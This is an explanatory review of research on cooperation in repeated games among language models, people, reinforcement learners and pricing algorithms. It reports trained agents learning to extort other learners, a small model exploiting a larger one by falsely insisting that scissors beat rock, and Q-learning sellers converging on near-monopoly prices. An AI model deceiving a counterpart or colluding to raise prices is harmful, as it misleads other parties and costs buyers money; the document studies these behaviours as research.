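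Liu and colleagues also tested the models without the instruction to reason, asking only for a move. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 7 percent of the time when it reasoned. For each model, they highlight the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most, which exaggerates the overall effect. Across all 28 pairs, going from two rounds of history to 80 lowered cooperation from 77 to 50 percent with reasoning, and from 75 to 60 percent without it. In some games reasoning raised cooperation. Gemma-3-12B, for example, contributed to the public good 53 percent of the time when it reasoned, up from zero.

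High cooperation without reasoning may also be a habit. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it neither reasoned nor saw any history, even though it could not reciprocate without that history. Another player could exploit such a habit, but the models played only against copies of themselves.

Liu and colleagues counted words in more than 378,000 samples of the models' reasoning and found that language about the future was more common in the pairs that kept cooperating. This does not establish that thinking about the future causes cooperation, because a model that has decided to defect might write less about future cooperation. For their last test, they therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the public goods game, selected for being forward-looking. After training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose from 50 to almost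 100 percent in that game, from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma.

The examples were not selected by the move chosen, but 98 percent of similarly filtered examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate whatever happens. The paper's printed prompts also use the same label, A0, for the cooperative move in three of the games. In the traveler's dilemma the label is A3, so the improvement there is the best evidence that the model learned more than a label. Testing the trained model against a persistent defector would show whether it still protects itself.

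### Do these results apply to stronger models?

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Among them, size poorly predicted which ones kept cooperating. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder, which is less than half as large, both kept cooperating in three games, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only one.

The two GPT-OSS models are the closest comparison because they come from the same developer and family. With two rounds of history, the larger model cooperated far more in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where both were above 90 percent. With 80 rounds, the larger model still cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly more in the traveler's dilemma, but both models cooperated at most 7 percent of the time in the other two games. Greater size made cooperation easier to start, but did not sustain it in those two games after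 a long record of defections.

A stronger model might recognise that it faces a copy of itself, or summarise a long history instead of continuing its pattern. It might also calculate that losing points in a few rounds of one-sided cooperation is worthwhile if it leads to hundreds of rounds of mutual gains. In the trust game, for example, a player who cooperates while the other defects gets either 2 points instead of 4 or no points, depending on the role. If that persuades the partner to cooperate, each gains 6 points in every later round. Against a committed defector, though, cooperating only loses points.

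## Intelligence and cooperation in people

Researchers can only compare people who already differ in intelligence, either across experiments or by sorting participants by test score. They cannot raise a person's intelligence for an experiment in the way they can give a language model a longer record of past play.

### Comparing universities

*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. It used each university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test, as a measure of ability. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score.

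These group-level data are weak evidence about ability. Jones knew the average score for each university but not the scores of the people who played. Universities with high averages may also have richer students, or students who know each other better, and either could affect cooperation. Even if ability is the cause, the averages cannot show whether able individuals cooperate more or whether everyone cooperates more in an able group.

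Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel tested players with Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. A pair's average score helped predict whether both players cooperated, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

### Sorting players by test score

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016; journal version 2019) provides the most detailed evidence. Students at the University of Warwick took a Raven test and came back two days later to play repeated games, with a new partner for each game. The researchers put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. They later asked roughly 100 participants to guess the reason, and only one or two mentioned intelligence.

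In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gained only 2 points and could lose the defector 23 in every later round. The continuation probability was 0.75 in some sessions and 0.5 in others. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at both, but requires more trust at 0.5. By the earlier grim trigger calculation, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is at least 16 percent at 0.75, and at least 38 percent at 0.5.

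When the chance of another round was 0.75, high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Cooperation later reached 80 to 90 percent in the high-scoring groups and about 40 percent in the low-scoring groups. When the chance was 0.5, cooperation was low in both, except in one high-scoring session where it rose. High scorers were therefore not simply more inclined to cooperate. They also gave similar answers to low scorers when the researchers asked whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice.

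Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using by the last five games, and what each strategy would have earned against the other players in the same kind of session. "Conditional cooperation" in the table covers grim trigger, tit for tat and similar strategies.

| Sessions | Players who always defect | Points per round from always defecting | Points per round from conditional cooperation |
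|---|---|---|---|
| High scores, 0.75 | 4% | 32.7 | 46.9 |
| Low scores, 0.75 | 44% | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| High scores, 0.5 | 60% | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Low scores, 0.5 | 77% | 27.9 | 25.2 |

In the low-scoring sessions at 0.75, nearly half the players defected. Even with that many defectors, conditional cooperation would have earned about 7 points a round more than constant defection. At 0.5, most low scorers also defected, but defection was the better choice there.

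High scorers decided faster and so played more games in the 45 minutes, but this extra practice explains only part of the gap. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds, 21 percent of high scorers and 43 percent of low scorers always defected at 0.75.

The researchers also grouped other participants by personality. Groups that scored high on agreeableness cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of that difference disappeared with experience. Highly conscientious groups cooperated less than others, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperating risks betrayal.

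### Small temptations and lapses

Proto and colleagues ran three more games at a continuation probability of 0.75. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 48 each, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does. In the battle of the sexes, the players must settle on one of two outcomes, each of which gives 48 to one player and 25 to the other. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. The last game adds a compromise worth 48 to each. A player who insists while the other gives way gets 52 and the other gets 12, but if both insist they get 10 each.

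| Game | Cooperative pattern | Immediate effect of breaking it | How often players broke it | Did high-scoring groups sustain it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Gain of 2 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both give way | Gain of 4 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag | Loss of 23 | 0.8% | No |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns at the better outcome | Loss of 25 or 48 | 1.9% | No |

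High and low scorers differed in how well they sustained cooperation only in games where a player could gain immediately by breaking the pattern. In the battle of the sexes, high scorers started taking turns sooner and did so more often, but both groups earned about the same and rarely stopped taking turns once they had started.

Proto and colleagues connect this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Low scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round of mutual cooperation. When the chance of another round is 0.75, a player can expect three more, so defecting gains 2 points now but loses an expected 69 if the partner then defects for good. A lapse can also reduce cooperation beyond the pair, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people who meet a defector are less likely to open the next game by cooperating. A small difference in lapses can therefore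 grow into a large difference in cooperation.

However, nobody observed the lapses directly. A player who defects after mutual cooperation may have forgotten the plan or underestimated the punishment. The 44 percent of low scorers who always defected had settled on a poor strategy rather than lapsing. The evidence fits a mixture of careless execution and poor strategic judgement, but does not show precisely how much each contributed.

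Intelligence was not assigned at random either. People who try hard at puzzles may also pay more attention to a game, whatever their ability. In their next study, the researchers paid participants for correct answers on the Raven test, partly to keep motivation from distorting the scores.

### When high and low scorers play together

Most people deal with others of mixed ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared sessions sorted by ability with mixed sessions at the University of Heidelberg. The 214 participants played the same prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.75.

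Over the first 20 games, players in high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10 percentage points more than those in mixed sessions and earned 2.5 points more per round. Players in low-scoring sessions cooperated 22 percentage points less than those in mixed sessions and earned 5.6 points less per round. In later games, the high-scoring sessions no longer had a significant lead over the mixed ones, while the low-scoring sessions remained just as far behind. Mixing raised average earnings because low scorers gained more from it than high scorers lost.

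After a round in which only their partner had defected, high scorers in mixed sessions were also less likely to cooperate than high scorers who played among themselves. Low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed sessions than among themselves, and they made fewer mistakes. Proto and colleagues estimated that low scorers mistakenly departed from their own strategy 7.1 percent of the time among themselves and 4.2 percent of the time in mixed sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for high scorers among themselves.

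To explain the harshness, the researchers model a population that starts with a mixture of always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat. After each game, some players switch to whichever strategy would do best against the current mixture. Universal defection can persist at any error rate. When players make more mistakes, cooperative pairs lose more of their gains to accidental punishment, so a wider range of starting mixtures ends in universal defection. Of the rest, more end with grim trigger and fewer with the forgiving tit for tat. A higher continuation probability has the opposite effect and favours tit for tat.

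How people respond to a mistake seems to depend on what caused it. Proto and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which the experimenters, not the players, introduced the mistakes, and people became more lenient. One possible reason is that punishment may make a careless partner more careful but cannot prevent mistakes the partner did not cause.

Knowing a partner's ability can also reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed players' intelligence to each other. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players trusted lower-ability partners less.

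### Spontaneous giving

Other well-known research seems to point the opposite way. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, found in ten studies that people who decided faster were more cooperative. They argued that people cooperate by habit because they learn from daily life that it usually pays. On this account, people who stop to think become greedier because they notice that cooperation doesn't pay in an anonymous game with a single round. Researchers have since compared these findings with the behavior of reasoning models.

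People who decide quickly may differ from slow deciders in other ways, so the crucial studies were the two that assigned participants to time limits at random. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these studies in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Each person in a group of four received $4, or a local equivalent, and chose how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and split it equally, so contributors got back half of each cent they contributed. Each group played once. Half the participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least that long.

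People under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than people who had to wait (95 percent confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more). In the original study, people under time pressure gave 8.6 points more, but the study had so few participants that this difference could have been chance.

Two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. If the analysis leaves out everyone who broke the time rule, quick deciders appear to give 10.4 points more. But slow deciders tend to give less in these games, and leaving out rule-breakers removes almost all of them from the time-pressure group, which can create a difference even if hurrying changes nobody's choice. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that their data give no evidence that time pressure causes people to cooperate. Since so many participants missed the deadline, though, their main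 comparison is a better test of the instruction to hurry than of hurrying itself.

A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand pooled 51 studies of one-shot games, with 15,850 participants. The studies used several methods to make people rely on intuition. The analysis found a positive link between intuition and cooperation in games where defecting always pays more. In the studies that used time pressure, cooperation was 1.3 percentage points higher under pressure when all participants were included, and 4.3 points higher when those who broke the time rule were excluded. If hurrying does increase cooperation, the effect is probably small.

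### One round and many

Even if reflection makes people greedier in one-shot games, this need not conflict with the results from Warwick and Heidelberg. A selfish person who thinks carefully about a single round should give nothing. In the Warwick game at 0.75, the same person should notice that gaining 2 points now could lose them far more later. Better reasoning can therefore lead to defection in a one-shot game and cooperation in a repeated one. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* describes the one-shot pattern in its title.

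Results from single-round games vary, however. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Burks and others in which one person chose how much to send to another, who could then send something back. People with higher test scores sent more in the first role. In the second role, they returned more after a generous transfer and less after a stingy one. Trust can be rewarded even in a single round if one player can respond to the other.

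The two lines of research also measure different things. A time limit changes how long a person thinks about one choice, while a Raven score reflects lasting differences between people. In the repeated games, those differences affected cooperation only after practice. By then, high scorers at Warwick took longer to defect than to cooperate, while low scorers took about the same time for both. Quick cooperation can be a habit that people learned because it earned them more, so its speed doesn't show that more thought would have made them defect.

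Players in the Warwick and Heidelberg games did not know which round would be the last. In games with a known last round, the same skills could help players see sooner that they gain by defecting earlier.

### What may not carry over to machines

If high scorers cooperate more because they lapse less, greater capability may bring little further benefit to machines that never lapse. A program that plays grim trigger follows its rule every time, but language models are less predictable. In Tewolde and colleagues' set-up, a model that gives a 95 percent chance of cooperating defects in an average of one round in 20, and its partner cannot tell these defections from lapses.

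Fatigue, which doesn't affect machines, probably didn't cause the difference between the human groups either, since players in Heidelberg chose the wrong move less often in the second half of the session than in the first. Practice mattered more, but a language model with fixed weights learns nothing from one partner to the next unless its prompt includes the earlier games. Tests that give such a model a single repeated game therefore resemble the opening games at Warwick, in which players' intelligence test scores made no difference.

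People also bring norms into the laboratory. In all 21 replication laboratories, participants gave away an average of at least 44 percent of their money in both conditions, although each would have earned more by keeping it. Some of this giving came from confusion, since about a third of participants failed the comprehension questions. But much of people's willingness to start by cooperating may come from habits of daily life, which a machine has only if its training or instructions supply them.

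The harsher treatment of unreliable partners seems more likely to carry over to machines. In the researchers' model, it follows from the payoffs and the error rate, so machines that learn which strategies yield higher payoffs could treat error-prone partners the same way.

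## Reinforcement learners: network size and awareness of other learners

In a laboratory prisoner's dilemma, people choose between two buttons, so defecting is as easy as cooperating. In many real dilemmas, one takes more skill than the other. A fishing crew can leave some fish for its neighbours without much planning, but driving the neighbours away is difficult. A reinforcement learner must discover by trial and error both which behaviour earns more and how to carry it out. A learner with a larger neural network may therefore behave differently simply because it can learn the more difficult behaviour.

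### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two simulated worlds in which cooperating and defecting each take a series of moves. In one of them, Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. The shooter earns no points for the hits but can then collect apples without a rival. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often players fired while both were in the game.

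In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close by. A wolf can cooperate by finding its partner before the hunt, or by finding the prey and waiting for the partner to arrive. Defection was measured as two minus the average number of wolves at a capture, so it was 0 if they always hunted together and 1 if they always hunted alone.

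Each learner used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. The standard version had two hidden layers of 32 units. In Gathering, learners became more aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. They rarely fired when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, because removing a rival then gained them nothing.

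Leibo and colleagues tested whether these worlds contained a prisoner's dilemma by having learners from the most peaceful and most aggressive conditions play each other and recording their average scores. When Gathering produced a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The two worlds could therefore have similar payoff tables.

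### Larger networks learned the harder behaviour

Leibo and colleagues then compared two network sizes, suggesting that size can be treated as a measure of cognitive capacity. Learners with the larger network defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, aggression is harder because it requires aiming at a moving target, while a peaceful player can collect apples and mostly ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because it requires coordinating with a partner, whom a lone hunter can ignore.

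The claim that larger agents defect more comes from the Gathering half of this result, but the Wolfpack half supports the opposite claim equally well. Neither half shows that a larger network made learners more or less inclined to cooperate, since the learners may have differed only in ability.

When Leibo and colleagues let learners train on a larger store of recent experience, defection fell in both worlds. They suggest that in Gathering, extra experience helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps the other player aim, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together. In Gathering, more experience therefore had the opposite effect from a larger network, though both might count as greater capability.

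### Patience without retaliation

In both worlds, learners that discounted the future less defected more. This seems to contradict the folk theorem, which relies on patient players.

In Gathering, a player who attacks a rival gives up apples now to collect more later. Suppose that the player gives up one apple now to aim, and that the rival's absence brings an extra tenth of an apple per step for 25 steps, starting five steps later. Those extra apples are worth about 0.55 of an apple now with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 2.1 apples with a discount factor of 0.99, so attacking is worthwhile only at the higher of the two.

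In the folk theorem, however, patience helps only because the partner will punish a defection later. The networks in Gathering processed only the current view of the grid and had no memory, so a player returning to the game could not remember who had removed it and retaliate. Greater patience raised the value of attacking without adding a matching threat of retaliation. The folk theorem also does not predict that independent learners will find a cooperative equilibrium where one exists.

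Leibo and colleagues offer this account of delayed rewards only for Gathering. The Wolfpack result is harder to explain, because waiting for a partner also delays a reward, so one might expect patience to help.

### Later tests of network size

Later work doesn't support a general link between network size and defection either. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used and trained the same network. When they explored little, meaning they seldom tried moves that looked worse, larger networks cooperated more. When they explored a lot during training, cooperation fell to similarly low levels at every network size. A larger store of experience also increased cooperation when agents explored little,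 as it had in Gathering and Wolfpack.

Each agent in this experiment saw only its own last move and those of its four neighbours, which makes 32 possible situations with two possible moves in each. The standard network, with 96 hidden units, could already represent any rule for choosing a move, so network size must have affected how the agents learned. Because every agent shared one network, the experiment cannot show what happens when an agent with a large network meets one with a small network.

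*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports that, among agents that can punish each other, networks with 128 nodes gave more consistent results than networks with 64. This difference in variability matters when comparing network sizes from only a few runs.

### Why independent learners drift into defection

An independent learner treats the other player as part of its surroundings. Suppose Ann and Bob both start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened before. With the payoffs used here, Ann averages 3 points a round by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. She therefore learns to defect more often, and so does Bob. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, so the learning stops.

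Ann would learn to cooperate if Bob already reciprocated strongly enough. Let p be the probability that Bob cooperates after Ann has cooperated, and q the probability that he does so after she has defected. Over a long game, constant cooperation earns Ann 3p a round, while constant defection earns her 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Cooperating is better when

3p > 1 + 4q.

If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, this is true of only one Bob in six. Even then, Bob is learning too, and if Ann happens to cooperate often at first, he may learn to exploit her before she learns to respond to him.

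Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, distinguish two difficulties for independent learners. Nothing steers the players towards a good equilibrium, and each learner's environment keeps changing because the other player is also learning, which standard methods ignore. Independent learning usually leads to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it does not always end badly for the players, and some learners that set prices have learned to set high ones.

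### Allowing for the other player's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a method called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. LOLA adjusts Ann's strategy to raise the score she would get after Bob's next learning step. If Ann were an independent learner, she would consider only her score against Bob's current strategy.

If a single number describes each player's strategy, a for Ann and b for Bob, LOLA changes a in proportion to

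∂V_A/∂a + η · (∂V_A/∂b) · (∂²V_B/∂a∂b),

where V_A and V_B are the players' expected scores and η is the size of Bob's learning step. An independent learner uses only the first term. The second multiplies how much Ann gains when b rises by how much a change in a alters the direction in which Bob learns.

Suppose a measures how strongly Ann reciprocates and b measures how often Bob cooperates. Ann gains when Bob cooperates more often, and stronger reciprocity makes cooperating more rewarding for him. Both factors are positive, so Ann has a reason to reciprocate more strongly even before doing so has benefited her.

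Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of independent learners with pairs of LOLA learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, the independent pairs averaged −1.98 a round and the LOLA pairs −1.06. The LOLA learners usually learned tit for tat.

Each player also scored higher by switching to LOLA, whichever type of learner it faced. Against an independent learner, a LOLA learner scored −1.28 and an independent learner scored −1.99. Against a LOLA learner, a LOLA learner scored −1.04 and an independent learner scored −1.54. A learner that went one level further and assumed its opponent was using LOLA scored −1.17 against a LOLA learner, lower than a LOLA learner did, and the opponent's score fell to −1.14.

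However, LOLA needs detailed knowledge of the other player. In a more complex game where players collect coloured coins, LOLA learners that could read the other's network cooperated by taking coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. When they had to estimate the other's strategy from its behaviour, that share fell to about 60 percent.

LOLA also makes an assumption that is false when both players use it. *COLA* (2022) points out that each learner treats the other as an independent learner it can steer, and ignores the other's attempts to steer it.

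### Extortion that turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues propose a method that works without reading the other player's network. An ordinary learner sees only the current game and changes its strategy after each batch of games. A "learning-aware" agent sees the record of many successive games, during which its partner updates its strategy several times, and trains to maximise its total reward across all of them. It can therefore discover that its current actions affect what its partner later learns to do.

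This kind of foresight first leads to exploitation. Learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners and kept most of the gains from cooperation. The ordinary learners responded by cooperating more because that raised their own scores.

When two extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Two players who stick to extortion gain nothing from each other, but these two were still learning and could stop extorting. Each could raise its own score only by raising the joint total, so each had a reason to cooperate more.

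Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other in groups that also contained ordinary learners, even if they began by always defecting. When every agent had the added capability of learning awareness from the start, they kept defecting. According to Meulemans and colleagues, these agents had no one whose learning they could watch, so they never found out that a reciprocating strategy could change a partner's behaviour.

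The analysis also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA learner simulates its partner taking one or more learning steps from the partner's current strategy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is itself trying to extort, and the pair learns to cooperate. If it simulates many, the simulated partner becomes an ordinary learner that is easy to extort. Both players then adopt strategies suited to exploiting that ordinary learner rather than the partner they actually face, and both score badly. Looking further ahead therefore reduced cooperation because it made each player's model of the other less accurate.

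Meulemans and colleagues found similar behaviour in a world where apples grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river. Learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. When playing with each other, they divided the work more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods and less often used a beam that freezes the other player. These experiments used only five training runs per method.

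### Adapting within a single game

These methods still divide the players into ordinary learners, which change quickly, and learning-aware agents, which change slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that one agent can fill both roles. A network that reads the whole history of a game can adapt quickly to its opponent during that game while its weights stay fixed, and training then changes the weights slowly from game to game.

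Weis and colleagues trained such agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. A lone defector scored 2, and the exploited cooperator scored −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

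They tried two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard method for independent learners. In the other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, a network learns to predict the coming moves and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and chooses more often the moves that do well in the simulation. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten training runs. Neither method required knowing how the other player learns.

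To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Some of these reward cooperation and others are best exploited, so the agent learned to work out what it was facing and to switch to a good reply within the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent always adapted to whatever paid best, the new agent could teach it, during the game, to accept an unequal bargain. The new agent learned to extort it.
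3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation within a game, and training then made this change permanent.

In the full experiment, the three stages happen together. The random strategies keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by other learning agents. Because both sides can be extorted, their attempts to extort each other turn into cooperation. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more as it went on. When they recognised an opponent that would not reciprocate, they mostly defected.

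In the second stage, the extortioner trained by simulation earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while the actor-critic extortioner earned about 1.25. In the third stage, pairs of actor-critic extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the run's random starting point. The causal account is therefore better supported for the simulation method, even though both methods led to cooperation in the full experiment.

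### When more information leads to defection

Weis and colleagues also changed the full experiment in two ways, and both changes ended in mutual defection.

| Opponents in training | Does the agent know whom it faces? | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents and random fixed strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Learning agents only | No | Mutual defection |
| Learning agents and random fixed strategies | Yes | Mutual defection |

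Without the random strategies, an agent gains little from learning to adapt during a game. The game is then between two independent learners, and it has the usual result for such a pair. For the simulation method, this test also replaced the games used in early training with random moves, so it changed more than the choice of opponents.

In the other test, each agent also received information about its opponent at the start of a game: either the exact probabilities of a fixed opponent's strategy or a signal that the opponent was a learning agent. The agent then no longer has to work out the strategy from the opponent's moves. It can learn one way of playing against fixed strategies and another against learning agents, and it doesn't have to adapt to the learning agents. If it doesn't adapt, the other agent gains nothing by rewarding it for cooperation.

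Knowing more about an opponent thus helped each agent choose a reply, but it also removed the uncertainty that had kept the agent responsive. That uncertainty had a similar effect to the small doubt in the 1982 reputation model, but through a different mechanism, since these agents have no reputation to protect from one game to the next.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found a related effect among 32 deep Q-learners that chose whom to play and saw the opponent's recent moves. When the learners saw only one past move, also showing them a number that identified the opponent reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 percent of interactions. Son and colleagues think this happened because defectors could single out unconditional cooperators and avoid players who would retaliate.

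When learners could see five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation stayed above 50 percent even if they knew the opponent's identity, and the difference from learners without that information was no longer statistically significant. A longer record thus seemed to offset the harm. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, however, agents could see the entire game and still defected once they knew whom they faced. That may not be a direct contradiction, because their agents' information revealed a fixed opponent's complete strategy, whereas the identity number here helps an agent recognise a player it has met before.

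### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues describe their approach as a scalable route to cooperation. They point out that large language models already adapt to their prompts and train on very diverse data, so ordinary training might produce cooperation without special mechanisms.

Their experiments support the mechanism but do not test whether it works at a larger scale. They used one game with two players and two moves, and recurrent networks with 128 units. Cooperation also depended on hiding the opponent's identity. Agents that know each other's names, or know which company's model they are facing, may be closer to the condition that ended in defection.

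The fixed length of the games could be another problem. Every game lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as a good enough stand-in for an endless game because their networks are small. A larger network might learn to recognise the last rounds and defect in them, and further training could then make it defect earlier, as experienced human players do.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained much larger networks, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, to maximise their own scores against copies of themselves in three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt did not name, every model at first scored above the level of mutual defection, but training brought all of them down towards it. In the other two games, the models ended up claiming everything for themselves. Neither the models' ability to adapt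 to a prompt nor any cooperative habits they had before training prevented these outcomes.

This result agrees with the test in which Weis and colleagues removed the random fixed strategies. Piche and colleagues also added earlier versions of a model to its opponents, but without a further change to the training, every run still ended in greedy play. The earlier versions of a model drifting towards defection may be too similar to each other to force it to adapt. The opponents did not include random fixed strategies, so the experiment does not rule out the route that Weis and colleagues propose. Piche and colleagues also found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, so the fixed length of 100 rounds seems less worrying.

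What did restore cooperation was a method called Advantage Alignment. Standard training makes a move more likely if it has a positive "advantage", meaning that it led to more reward than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second quantity, which is proportional to

(the other player's advantage now) × (the sum of one's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most).

If recent rounds have gone well for a player, the second factor is positive, and training reinforces moves that benefit the other player rather than moves that hurt them, as it does after bad rounds. This makes reciprocity part of the learning rule. The method also avoids the main obstacle to using LOLA on language models, which is that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

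One of the three games, Trust-and-Split, shows the difference. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. Two players who always claim all ten get five coins each and average 27.5 points a round. They would average 50 if they always gave all the coins to the player with the winning hand.

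| What the model trained to increase | Average score against its own kind | Average score against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total score | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Its own score, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Models trained on the total score cooperated very well, but a greedy player could easily exploit them. Models trained with Advantage Alignment achieved less of the joint gain but were much harder to exploit. They mostly reciprocated, though they took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1.

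Size did not protect a model from an opponent trained to exploit it. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times as large but was set to reason only briefly. The smaller model learned to take a growing share of the points, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Stronger models may be harder to fool about the rules. When the same small model was trained against a fixed opponent that had learned through Advantage Alignment, it could not exploit that opponent and learned to cooperate.

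Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues used their Qwen settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method also requires the other player's advantages during training, though not afterwards. One developer training several agents can supply them, but rival companies may be unwilling to share them. Weis and colleagues' approach doesn't require them, so each company could in principle adopt it without the others' help.

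## Pricing agents and collusion

Two shops that sell similar goods and can change their prices every day play a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means keeping prices high. Buyers then pay more, so in this game the public gains when cooperation breaks down.

Most experiments use the market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Each unit costs the seller 1, and buyers can choose either product or neither. If the sellers meet only once, the equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest if both charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. With 100 potential buyers, the profits per round are:

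| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, but both earn about 50% more if they both charge the high price than if they both charge the low one. About 94 of the 100 buyers purchase at the low price and 73 at the high price.

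A seller free to choose any price does best against a rival at 1.92 by charging about 1.66, which earns 41.2. Grim trigger deters this if the sellers' discount factor is at least

(41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learners set prices in this market. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, one for the future profit from each price in each situation. Here there were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the learner updates a single entry:

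new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. Each seller learned independently, choosing prices at random at first and gradually shifting to the price with the highest estimate.

Across a wide range of settings, the sellers earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought. In the main experiment, the share was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

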